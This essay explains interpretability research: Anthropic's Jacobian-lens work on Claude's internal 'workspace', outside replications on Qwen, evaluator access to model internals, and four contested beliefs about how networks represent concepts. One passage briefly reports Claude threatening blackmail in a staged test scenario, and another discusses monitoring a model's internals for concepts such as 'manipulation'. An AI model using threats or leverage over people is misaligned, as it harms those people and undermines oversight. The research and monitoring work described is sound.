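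Other results were weaker. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The researchers also couldn't make sense of some of the lens's word lists. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that part of the claim is true almost by construction, because directions chosen for their effect on what the model says should affect what it reports. The results on hidden reasoning are more surprising.

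The lens can also show a word that the model isn't using. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. Someone monitoring a model with the lens would therefore need to intervene in this way to learn whether a word such as "manipulation" affects what the model is doing.

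### What outsiders have reproduced and disputed

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company released code for the method and worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, on a demonstration using open-weight models. The code includes the prompts from the experiments. Outsiders can therefore use the method on other models but not on Claude.

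Anthropic also invited comments from neuroscientists, philosophers and a rival laboratory, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, received an advance draft and tried the method with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda says that they replicated the core claims, but the details are mixed:

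| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Hidden steps in factual questions | Swapping the answers worked better than swapping the hidden steps |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Failed |

The result on factual questions matters most, because it concerns the same kind of prompt as the spider. The comparison with swapped answers helped to rule out the simpler explanation in Claude but not in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. He attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to possible experimenter error or a weaker model. These guesses are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that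 they are right.

Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that Claude has some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda is more doubtful about an experiment in which Claude sometimes threatened blackmail in a staged scenario after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing those directions may simply have stopped Claude from writing the words, which would itself change the rest of the text.

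The comparison with the brain is more contested. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the work a landmark but say it has not yet fully shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that marks conscious access in people. The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors consider the case for a global workspace "not conclusive". One can doubt the comparison and still accept that Claude holds "spider" in a readable form as an intermediate step toward the answer "8".

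In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which a small disturbance grows consistently as it passes through the layers. They take no position on whether such features must belong to a global workspace, but argue that this bias explains the earlier results. If so, some of the properties that seem to distinguish the J-space may come from how the lens selects directions.

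Other outsiders have computed lenses for many more models. *jspace lenses* offers them for five open-weight models, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides one for a model with about 950 billion weights, so the calculation is feasible even on very large models. Someone has to test each model separately to learn whether a swap along the resulting directions would change an answer.

### What another model can show about Claude

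A result on Qwen is evidence about Claude only to the extent that the two models are alike in the relevant way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment on Qwen would succeed 40 per cent of the time if the claim about Claude were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. A success would then double the odds that the claim is true. A failure would multiply them by 60/80, or 0.75, a much smaller change. Failures count for less because they have many other explanations: a smaller model may be unable to do the task without writing out the steps, a different architecture may store the intermediate step elsewhere, and the outside researchers may have made a mistake.

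A lens's output also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases that take several tokens in English. Nanda's team found that four of these tokens appeared in the lens when the genre or context of a sentence was unclear. Three are phrases used to ask what something means, and the fourth means "this sentence". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, though removing them had little effect. A lens on a model without such tokens could miss the same state. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge's name is longer than one token, and when the researchers told Claude not to think about it, Claude's lens showed only "bridge".

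The more general a finding about other models is, the more likely it is to hold for Claude. If models from several developers, with different designs and training data, all hold hidden steps in directions tied to words, Claude probably does too. But the percentages for Claude can't be inferred from other models, and neither can the effects of Anthropic's training. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report that when they told Claude not to think of something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82 per cent of trials, against 30 per cent in the version from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Checking this result requires both versions of Claude, so experiments on Qwen can't do it.

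Researchers can avoid the difficulty by making their claims about open-weight models. McCoy and colleagues did this with seven language models. In one experiment, they edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They have released only part of their code, but anyone who doubts their results on the language models can download the same weights and write the missing code. This doesn't help people who need to know about Claude.

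### Access without release

Developers have serious reasons for withholding weights. They cannot recall the weights once others have copied them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A competitor could also sell the model without having paid to train it. These reasons apply much less to supervised access, in which outsiders choose the tests and the developer runs them on its own machines, without releasing the weights. To check the spider result, an outsider would supply new prompts, name the directions to swap, add random directions for comparison and receive the answers. The developer might still want to limit how many raw activations it shares, in case they help someone copy the model.

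Dehaene and Naccache prepared their commentary on Claude while the paper was still changing, and exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research. They had asked for a test of whether information enters the J-space suddenly. Analyses added after their first draft indicated that Claude's early layers represent both readings of ambiguous evidence, while the J-space in later layers quickly settles on one. So outsiders without access to the weights can influence which experiments a developer runs. But Anthropic ran these experiments itself, and the two neuroscientists had to take the results on trust.

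In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. To test claims about representations, these evaluators would need to record activations, change them and run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. Reading internal reports and questioning staff may teach them a great deal about a company's safety practices but wouldn't let them run these tests. Public disclosure doesn't meet this need either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose, and a company can raise its score by publishing more about its data or policies without letting anyone measure activations. Evaluators would also need permission to publish failures, since outsiders who hear only of successful checks can't tell how many failed.

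## Four widespread beliefs about what networks represent

An evaluator with full access to a model still has to decide where to look. Researchers usually start from general beliefs about how networks represent things, and four of these are widespread: that single units store human concepts, that successive layers build abstract concepts from simpler ones, that concepts are directions that add together, and that different networks arrive at the same representations. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

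### Single units store human concepts

Freiesleben considers Chris Olah's research group perhaps the strongest proponents of this belief. In 2020 they described the units of image networks as storing separate concepts and the calculations between units as something like logical reasoning with those concepts. If they are right, a unit should be active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise, and removing it should damage the network's handling of that concept and little else.

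Much of their evidence came from activation maximisation. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. People then look at the finished image and say what they see in it. Freiesleben points out that the image varies greatly with the starting noise and the exact quantity the program maximises. The cat heads, car bodies and bees mentioned earlier came from three such runs on one unit.

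A unit with a single input can show the same effect. Suppose its activation is |x|, where x runs from −1 (a picture of a car) to 1 (a picture of a cat). A program that adjusts x to maximize the activation draws a cat if it starts at x = 0.1 and a car if it starts at x = −0.1. Someone who saw only the cat would call the unit a cat detector. The images generated from real networks also look unnatural and ambiguous, so people tend to find the concepts they expect, and the images don't show how the rest of the network uses the unit.

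Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They compared each unit with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, in a large collection of labelled pictures. For each unit they marked the 0.5 per cent of locations where it was most active, and compared this region with the region labelled with the concept:

overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one region

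A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples shown score only about 0.3.

Suppose the unit's region and the labelled region each contain 100 pixels. The unit passes even if they share only 8 pixels, because 8/192 is about 0.042. A score of 0.3 requires about 46 shared pixels (46/154), nearly half of each region. The method also keeps some scores low. If sky fills 5 per cent of the locations in the comparison and the unit's region fills 0.5 per cent, a unit that marks nothing but sky can score at most 0.1. Bau and colleagues add that a different threshold would change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That justifies using the score to compare networks, but not calling a unit with a score of 0.05 an airplane detector.

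Their best evidence for the belief is a rotation test on AlexNet. They randomly rotated the activations of its last convolutional layer, which mixed the layer's 256 units without losing any information, yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. This result contradicts earlier reports that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, repeats the conclusion.

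Barez and colleagues give a reason why concepts may line up with individual units. The function that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately, so which quantity is on which unit affects what the network computes. They call such a set of units a privileged basis. In the residual stream of a transformer, no function singles out individual units, so there is no comparable reason to expect concepts to line up with them.

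Units can be special without each storing a concept. Freiesleben reports that in ResNet, the most interpretable network Bau and colleagues tested, only a small fraction of units passed the 0.04 threshold, about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and as many as 37 units matched "airplane". When Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed units in 2018, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on particular classes fell by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

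Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because the units may be backups for one another, like a and b in max(a, b), and removing them all could then do severe harm. But a concept with 37 interchangeable units isn't stored in any one of them, so the belief is doubtful either way.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos asked in 2020 whether networks benefit from units that prefer one class of picture. A common measure of this preference is

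selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ its average for the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training error that either rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it could improve accuracy, and rewarding it made accuracy worse. In a follow-up, networks with less selective units coped better with natural changes to images, though more selective ones could resist some deliberate attacks better.

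These experiments are strong evidence that networks don't need a unit for each output class, but weaker evidence about concepts in general. A unit for wheels would be active for cars, lorries and bicycles, so it would have low class selectivity even if it detected wheels perfectly.

In language models, the theme a unit appears to represent can also depend on the text used to examine it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, often found a clear common theme in the sentences that activated a unit most strongly. When they repeated this on the same model with a different collection of text, the theme changed. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four datasets.

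For example, suppose a unit's activation is 3d + 2s, where d is the number of dates in a sentence and s is the number of song titles. In an encyclopedia full of dates, the top sentences will mostly contain dates. In a set of music reviews without dates, they will all contain song titles. A list of top sentences shows only what activates the unit most in one collection, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several collections.

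*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some units may avoid the problem. It studies units tied to predicting one particular next token, which are more likely to serve the same function in any context, and it draws their top examples from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It acknowledges that a unit could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. The exception is also narrow, because most units lack such an obvious connection to an output.

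By 2026 most research had moved away from single units because so many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. However, Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that the wide hidden layers inside transformers are more interpretable than people had assumed. The belief is therefore still reasonable as a hypothesis to test about a particular unit, but not as an assumption about units in general.

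### Layers build abstract concepts from simpler ones

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three founders of deep learning, wrote in 2015 that each layer transforms its input into a slightly more abstract representation. The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly describes networks as combining simpler features into more abstract ones, starting from pixels. On this view, edges make up shapes, shapes make up wheels, and wheels help make up cars. Disturbing the representation of an edge should then disturb the representations of the things built from it.

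Scientists in other fields have adopted the belief. Duede discusses a network from 2018 that predicts how much energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. Its developers saw that the first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table, and that later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge", and explained this by comparing the network with image networks. Duede objects that nobody had a good reason to believe the layers represented such things in the first place, so a theory about how the layers combine them can't give them that reason.

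One argument for the belief is that convolutional networks resemble the brain. Early cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and later cells respond to combinations of edges. These networks also have layers and recognise objects well, so people infer that they work the same way. Duede compares this to saying that airplanes can fly because birds also have wings. The philosopher Catherine Stinson has pointed to large differences. For example, roughly ten times as much information flows backward as forward in the visual cortex, while an ordinary deep network has no backward flow when it processes a picture. This is a good objection to the inference, although a network without backward flow could still build wholes out of parts.

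Saliency maps seem to offer more direct evidence that networks recognise objects by combining their parts, but Duede argues that these maps fit too many explanations. A map for a picture of an eagle may highlight the beak, eyes and white head. The network may still rely on the blurred background typical of wildlife photographs, and the inactivity of some units may matter as much as the activity of others. Even a perfect map would show which pixels mattered but not whether the network first found a beak and then used it to find an eagle.

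The remaining argument comes from mathematics. A network with three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), which is a composition of functions but not necessarily of concepts. Suppose the first layer turns the inputs (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and the second layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers. The result is (x₁, x₂) again, so the network has composed two functions but its output is no more abstract than its input. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph may preserve information about the orchard, but it represents the painting. Likewise, each layer may represent the layer before it without representing any part of the target.

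Duede shows that these arguments are weak, but measurements of trained networks give the belief some support. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth, whether the network was trained to recognise objects or scenes. Their method's labels were also more trustworthy in the fifth layer. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of these labels in the fifth layer and 37 per cent in the first, compared with 91 and 82 per cent respectively for labels written by people.

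Part of this pattern follows from the design of the network. A unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of the picture, so it couldn't respond to a whole airplane whatever it had learned. The measurements also don't show that the object detectors use the texture detectors. Showing that takes an intervention, such as the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" in a middle layer of Claude and changed the number of legs in its answer. That experiment is good evidence that later layers use an intermediate result, but not that they combine simpler concepts into more abstract ones.

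Other evidence suggests that image networks often don't represent whole objects. Freiesleben cites findings that they rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on global shape. A network can recognise a cat by its fur without representing how its head, legs and tail fit together.

The belief fits transformers even less well. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so layer 20 can use what the word vectors contributed without using anything that layers 1 to 19 added. Heap and colleagues did find that features in trained language models respond to a wider range of words in deeper layers, so there is some trend toward abstraction. As of 2026, the belief fairly describes the average trend in image networks, but researchers have to show separately that any particular concept is built out of simpler ones. A comparison with image networks can't replace experiments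 on the chemistry network itself.

### Concepts are directions that add together

Many researchers accept that single units don't store concepts and say that networks distribute each concept over many units. Duede argues that this leads to a dilemma. On one interpretation, every unit still stands for a set of things, and the overlap of several sets picks out one thing. Units for birds, swimmers and animals that cannot fly would together pick out penguins. But this assumes that each unit has a definite meaning, which is just what people wanted to establish.

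On the other interpretation, every unit helps represent everything, so only the whole network represents any one thing. Changing one weight therefore changes how the network represents everything. This would explain why concepts are so hard to find in networks, but it gives no reason to think that there are stable parts to find.

The linear representation hypothesis is an alternative to Duede's two interpretations. It holds that the part of a network that carries a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed weighting of a layer's units. In the earlier example of two units that respond to both cats and cars, neither unit stands for cats, but a weighted sum of the two gives the number of cats. A concept can therefore be spread over every unit and still have a part of its own. Experiments are needed to establish whether any particular network works this way.

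Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best way to represent all concepts, from a weak version, in which directions represent only some concepts. In both versions, a weighted sum should measure how strongly a concept is present, and adding more of the concept's direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. McCoy and colleagues note that the hypothesis unites several popular methods, including arithmetic on word vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

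A layer with 768 units has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis says that models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that overlap a little. Suppose that three concepts share two units. A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. The reading for each concept is the weighted sum of the activations along its direction:

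| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer replaces negative readings with zero, it reads A on its own exactly. Two concepts together give weaker readings, and all three cancel out. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Larger layers have much less interference. In a layer of 768 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04 (1/√768).

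Superposition would also explain why single units respond to unrelated things, since the first unit in the example changes with all three concepts. But such mixed units don't prove superposition, because they can appear even when a network has enough units for every concept, as Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024. Barez and colleagues cite this work and therefore still call superposition a hypothesis about large language models rather than an established fact.

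The weak version of the linear hypothesis has considerable support. Researchers have changed how models treat true and false statements, and whether they refuse requests, by moving activations along a single direction.

The strong version has clear counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle of four seasons shows why this is a problem. If spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), getting from spring to summer means adding (−1, 1), but getting from summer to autumn means adding (−1, −1). No single direction means "one season later", even though the circle represents the order of the seasons. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found another counterexample in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Some of these networks marked an item's position in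 a list by the size of their activations rather than the direction.

Word order is another problem. If a sentence is represented as the sum of its words' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine each word with its role before adding the results. In the simplest case, cats is 2, dogs is 3, the subject goes on the first unit and the object goes on the second. "Cats chase dogs" is then (2, 3) and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 2).

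They tested this idea on small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. They replaced the part of each network that encodes the list with an equation built from letters and positions, and the rest of the network produced its answers from the equation's output. When the equation used each letter's position counted from both ends, at least 99.98 per cent of the answers were right in all ten networks. An equation that recorded only which letters were present did very badly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter.

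McCoy and colleagues doubt that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have separate, unrelated directions. That would make the simple sum work, but the model would have to learn a direction for every combination of word and role. Their equations also worked for combinations absent from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject when "scientist" had appeared only in other roles. These results amend the linear hypothesis more than they refute it, since the representations of word-role pairs still add together and a linear calculation can usually separate them.

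If directions are the right units, researchers still need to know which directions to choose. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two tests. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that a set of directions reproduces. Stability is roughly how often the directions stay distinguishable when several are active at once. If K directions are active, no two of them may overlap by as much as

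1 / (2K − 1)

With two directions active, the limit on overlap is one third. The small dictionary described earlier fails this test because its directions (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.8, and the activations (3, 4) accordingly had two different decompositions.

On these tests, single units score high on fidelity, because they automatically reproduce the activations, but low on stability. Existing sparse autoencoders tend to be more stable but less faithful. Hu and colleagues trained a version in which a direction becomes active only when its value passes a learned threshold. It had the best average on both tests in all eight combinations of model and data, and its stability was always above 98 per cent. Across 40 comparisons, autoencoders with more stable directions also tended to have directions with one clear meaning.

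The low score for single units depends partly on how one measures overlap. Any two units are perpendicular by ordinary angles, but Hu and colleagues use a measure derived from the activations, because one can stretch or mix a layer's activations and undo this in the next step without changing any output. This choice is reasonable, but someone who thinks individual units are special could reject it. Both tests also assume that activations are sums of directions. Poor fidelity would be evidence against that assumption, but good fidelity doesn't prove it. Autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments also reproduced most of the variation even though most of their directions were wrong.

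Their most surprising result came from comparing directions with human concepts. They used HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings with a limited set of basic components. Only about 1 per cent of these components matched a single direction, and most required a combination of more than six, drawn from different layers. A search over combinations can improve a match by luck. The match did not improve when the combinations spanned more layers, but this rules out only some kinds of luck. The 1 per cent figure doesn't have this problem because it involves no combinations. So even if directions are the basic units of a network, a single direction will seldom correspond to a single human concept.

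As of 2026, the linear hypothesis is best treated as an approximation that works well for some concepts and badly for others, such as the order of the days of the week.

### Different networks arrive at the same representations

Olah's group also argued in 2020 that certain tasks require certain concepts, so any network that learns such a task will develop them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them are modelling the same world.

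Two networks have different units, so researchers can't compare their activations number by number. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. If two networks process the same 1,000 pictures, a researcher can list the ten others with the most similar activations to each picture in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. An average of four gives a score of 0.4, against about 0.01 for random lists. A score far above chance may still be weak evidence of learning, because two networks with random weights can also agree on neighbours if similar pictures stay similar as they pass through. As with probes, researchers need to compare the score with that of untrained networks.

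Barez and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "convergence". Weak universality means that networks develop the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, possibly in different internal formats. Strong universality means that the representations themselves become alike. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak claim in features, circuits and attention patterns that recur across models. The strong claim rests mostly on similarity scores, and they cite two 2026 studies, one led by Fabian Gröger and the other by Koepke, that found such results fragile.

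The list experiments by McCoy and colleagues fit this division well. Four network designs, each trained on three tasks, all used the same general method of combining letters with positions, but the details varied with the task. Networks that copied a list generally relied more on positions counted from the left, while networks that reversed it generally relied more on positions counted from the right, with some exceptions that depended on the design.

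Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they have human concepts, because they could all agree on something else. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, which defines the class, or laces and pleats, as people do. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in the training pictures.

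Transfer learning makes it unlikely that networks use only accidents of this last kind. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one set of images, keep most of it, and adjust it for a new task with little new data. This works well, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned only quirks of the original images. But a texture typical of sweaters would be just as reusable as their shape, so success at a new task doesn't show that the network uses the features people use.

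Been Kim and colleagues found more specific evidence using concept activation vectors. One image network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and another associated aprons with women. These are human concepts, though not always ones a designer would want a network to use. But the method can only find concepts for which a person supplies examples, so it can't show how many of a network's features aren't human concepts.

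Adversarial examples show that there are such features. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could add noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, after which a network classified it as a gibbon. A simple linear classifier shows how tiny changes can have such an effect. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, from 0 to 1. An attacker raises x slightly wherever the weight is positive and lowers it wherever the weight is negative. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every number by 0.01, the score moves by

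150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

No pixel changes visibly, but the changes all push the score in the same direction. Although deep networks aren't linear, they often respond to small changes in a picture linearly enough for the attack to work.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the faint patterns that mislead networks are not nonsense but carry real information about what a picture shows, even though people can't see them. They imperceptibly altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, and then labelled each picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new collection contained cats labelled "dog". A fresh network trained on this collection did far better than chance on unaltered pictures. It must have learned to do so from the faint patterns, because the labels contradicted what a person would see.

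The same result helps explain why an adversarial picture made for one network often fools another. If both have learned the same faint patterns, disturbing those patterns will mislead both. Networks can thus resemble one another in the same ways that they differ from people, which supports the part of the belief that networks resemble one another but undermines the part that they resemble people.

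Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. This is plausible for images, where people notice only a small part of what the pixels contain, but less so for language models, which learn from human writing.

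## Why unchecked beliefs about representation persist

Researchers often state these four beliefs without the qualifications the evidence warrants. Duede blames the ambiguity of the word "representation", which lets readers mistake a harmless statement about what a layer does for a claim about what it corresponds to in the world. Duede also blames the opacity of networks, which prevents anyone from settling the question by inspecting them, "allowing certain conceptions and misconceptions to become entrenched".

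### The entrenchment thesis

This explanation contains three claims that need different evidence: the beliefs are widespread, nobody has verified them, and they last because networks are opaque.

For the first claim, Duede quotes influential papers and works through one example from materials science. The quotations show that the beliefs appear in print, but not how many researchers hold them or how literally they mean what they write. Duede thinks AI researchers can recognize one another's loose wording, and worries more about philosophers and scientists in other fields. The beliefs may therefore be more common among people who read AI papers than among those who write them.

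The second claim was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because experiments have since supported some specific claims, such as that Claude uses an internal state for "spider" to work out how many legs an animal has. The general beliefs can still be called unverified when people use them to infer what an untested network must contain.

The third claim is the hardest to test because almost all the networks in question are opaque, leaving no transparent group for comparison. But if a belief about networks spread unchecked even though it was easy to check, something other than opacity must have helped it spread.

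Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a critique of their own field from 2018, describe such a belief. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. In its basic form, it takes the values that one unit produces for a batch of examples and rescales each value h:

new h = (h − average) / standard deviation

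Batch normalization shifts and scales a batch of activations to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy said that the technique works because it reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of hidden activations during training. They never specified how to measure this change, but another paper from the same year called it "well known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported evidence that the explanation may be wrong.

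Opacity makes many checks harder, but it can't explain why people skip the easy ones. Anyone training a network can record its activations and calculate how their distribution changes, so opacity did not prevent people from checking this explanation. It lasted because it was too vague to test as stated and came with a technique that worked.

### Names, pictures and borrowed ideas

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott ridiculed the common habit of naming parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they will do. A programmer who hopes to write a program that understands language may name its main loop UNDERSTAND. People who read the program, including the programmer, may then come to believe that the loop understands something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested naming the loop G0034 instead and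 then trying to convince people that it implements part of understanding.

A chemist who calls unit 212 "the charge unit" assumes that it represents charge, which still has to be argued. Researchers risk making the same kind of assumption when they use labels for a sparse autoencoder's directions, especially if a language model wrote the labels.

Lipton and Steinhardt found that suggestive terms, such as "thought vectors" and "reading comprehension", were still common four decades later. "Reading comprehension" had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Danqi Chen and colleagues examined one such dataset in 2016 and found that a single sentence of the news article was enough to answer 73 per cent of the questions, and that only 2 per cent required several sentences. Once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later researchers must either keep using it or confuse readers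 by replacing it.

In a less obvious example, Duede notes that AI researchers use "layer" and "level" interchangeably. A layer is a row of units in a wiring diagram. "Level" also suggests levels of organisation, as when cells make up organs and organs make up animals. Someone who reads that a network has many levels of representation may therefore expect each level to be built from the concepts in the one below. Such wording plausibly affects what readers believe, but Duede, like Lipton and Steinhardt, argues from examples. Measuring the effect would require an experiment in which two groups read the same result described in different terms.

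Pictures can persuade people in a similar way. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability researchers too often build intuition instead of stating hypotheses that could be proven wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, this criticism covered heatmaps and pictures of what a component responds to. Such a picture may suggest a good hypothesis, but it doesn't show what result would count against that hypothesis.

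The claim "this unit helps the network recognise wheels" is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any response to a wheel. A more testable claim is that removing the unit will lower accuracy on vehicles by at least ten points and on animals by at most one. Lee and colleagues think that research based on interventions comes closer to making claims of this kind, though many of its hypotheses are still only weakly or moderately testable.

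Some defences of a belief make it impossible to refute. If nobody can find the simple concepts that a layer supposedly combines, a defender can say that these concepts are "micro-features" too complex for people to recognise. Duede replies that this claim needs at least as much support as the original one. If people couldn't recognise these features even in principle, it is hard to see what reason they could have for believing the features exist.

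Comparisons with the brain make claims about a model's internal representations sound more credible than they are. Baker and colleagues observe that neuroscientists who find a correlation between a brain response and a stimulus often infer that later brain areas use the information. AI researchers who borrow the word "representation" from neuroscience can easily make the same inference about models.

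Comparing neural networks to brains also hides a difference in the evidence. Duede accepts that brains contain detailed models of the world, but says we know this because people express what they know, not because anyone has read the models from neurons. A network that outputs only the energy of a compound gives no such evidence. The contrast is weaker for chatbots because they also make statements about the world, but those statements don't reveal which internal states produced them.

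### Rewards for positive results

Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that researchers' incentives make these problems worse. Reviewers favour novelty, journalists like comparisons with people, and investors sometimes fund a company because of one paper. Strong results can also make authors and reviewers less critical of the explanations offered for them. In 2018 Gábor Melis and colleagues showed that a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings. When the designs were tuned equally carefully, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

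If researchers publish only positive results, readers can't tell how often a kind of claim fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers test 100 claims about representations, 20 of which are true. The tests support 16 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones. If only these 24 results are published, a third of the published claims are false, and readers never learn about the other 76 tests.

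Lipton and Steinhardt want reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. By that standard, a paper that gets an improvement from one simple idea and reports two negative results should rank above a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without showing which one produced it. They say that their account of the causes is speculation. They also admit to faults in their own work, including a case where Steinhardt explained a result by the high dimensionality of the data without running an experiment on dimensionality.

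Speculation does little harm if authors label it. The paper that introduced dropout compares the technique at length to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section called "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake the comparison for a finding.

### How a chemistry network acquired "domain knowledge"

Duede's example is ElemNet, the network described earlier that predicts a compound's formation energy. In *ElemNet*, Jha, Ward and colleagues (2018) gave the network 17 layers and 86 inputs, one for each element's share of the compound. For table salt, the sodium and chlorine inputs are each 0.5 and the rest are 0. The network's average error was 0.050 electronvolts per atom. The best conventional method had an error of 0.071, even though it used 145 chemical and physical attributes chosen by experts.

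To find out why ElemNet worked so well, Jha and colleagues recorded the activations of three layers and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. In the first layer, elements from the same column of the periodic table formed clusters, and the alkali metals appeared in the right order. The clusters were less clear in the second layer and had almost disappeared by the eighth.

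The first of these findings is better evidence than Duede allows. When the input is a pure element, each unit in the first layer computes

h = max(0, w + b)

where w is the unit's weight for that element. Before training, these weights are normally random, so there is no reason for sodium's to resemble potassium's more than chlorine's. The clusters therefore suggest that training gave chemically similar elements similar weights. Nobody had given the network the periodic table, so this is a real discovery about what it learned, though it doesn't show how later layers use the similarity.

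The evidence about later layers is weaker. The eighth layer has 256 units, so a plot of two directions could miss clusters along others. Jha and colleagues also removed pure elements from the training data, because a pure element's formation energy is zero by definition. The eighth layer's response to pure sodium may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles sodium in compounds.

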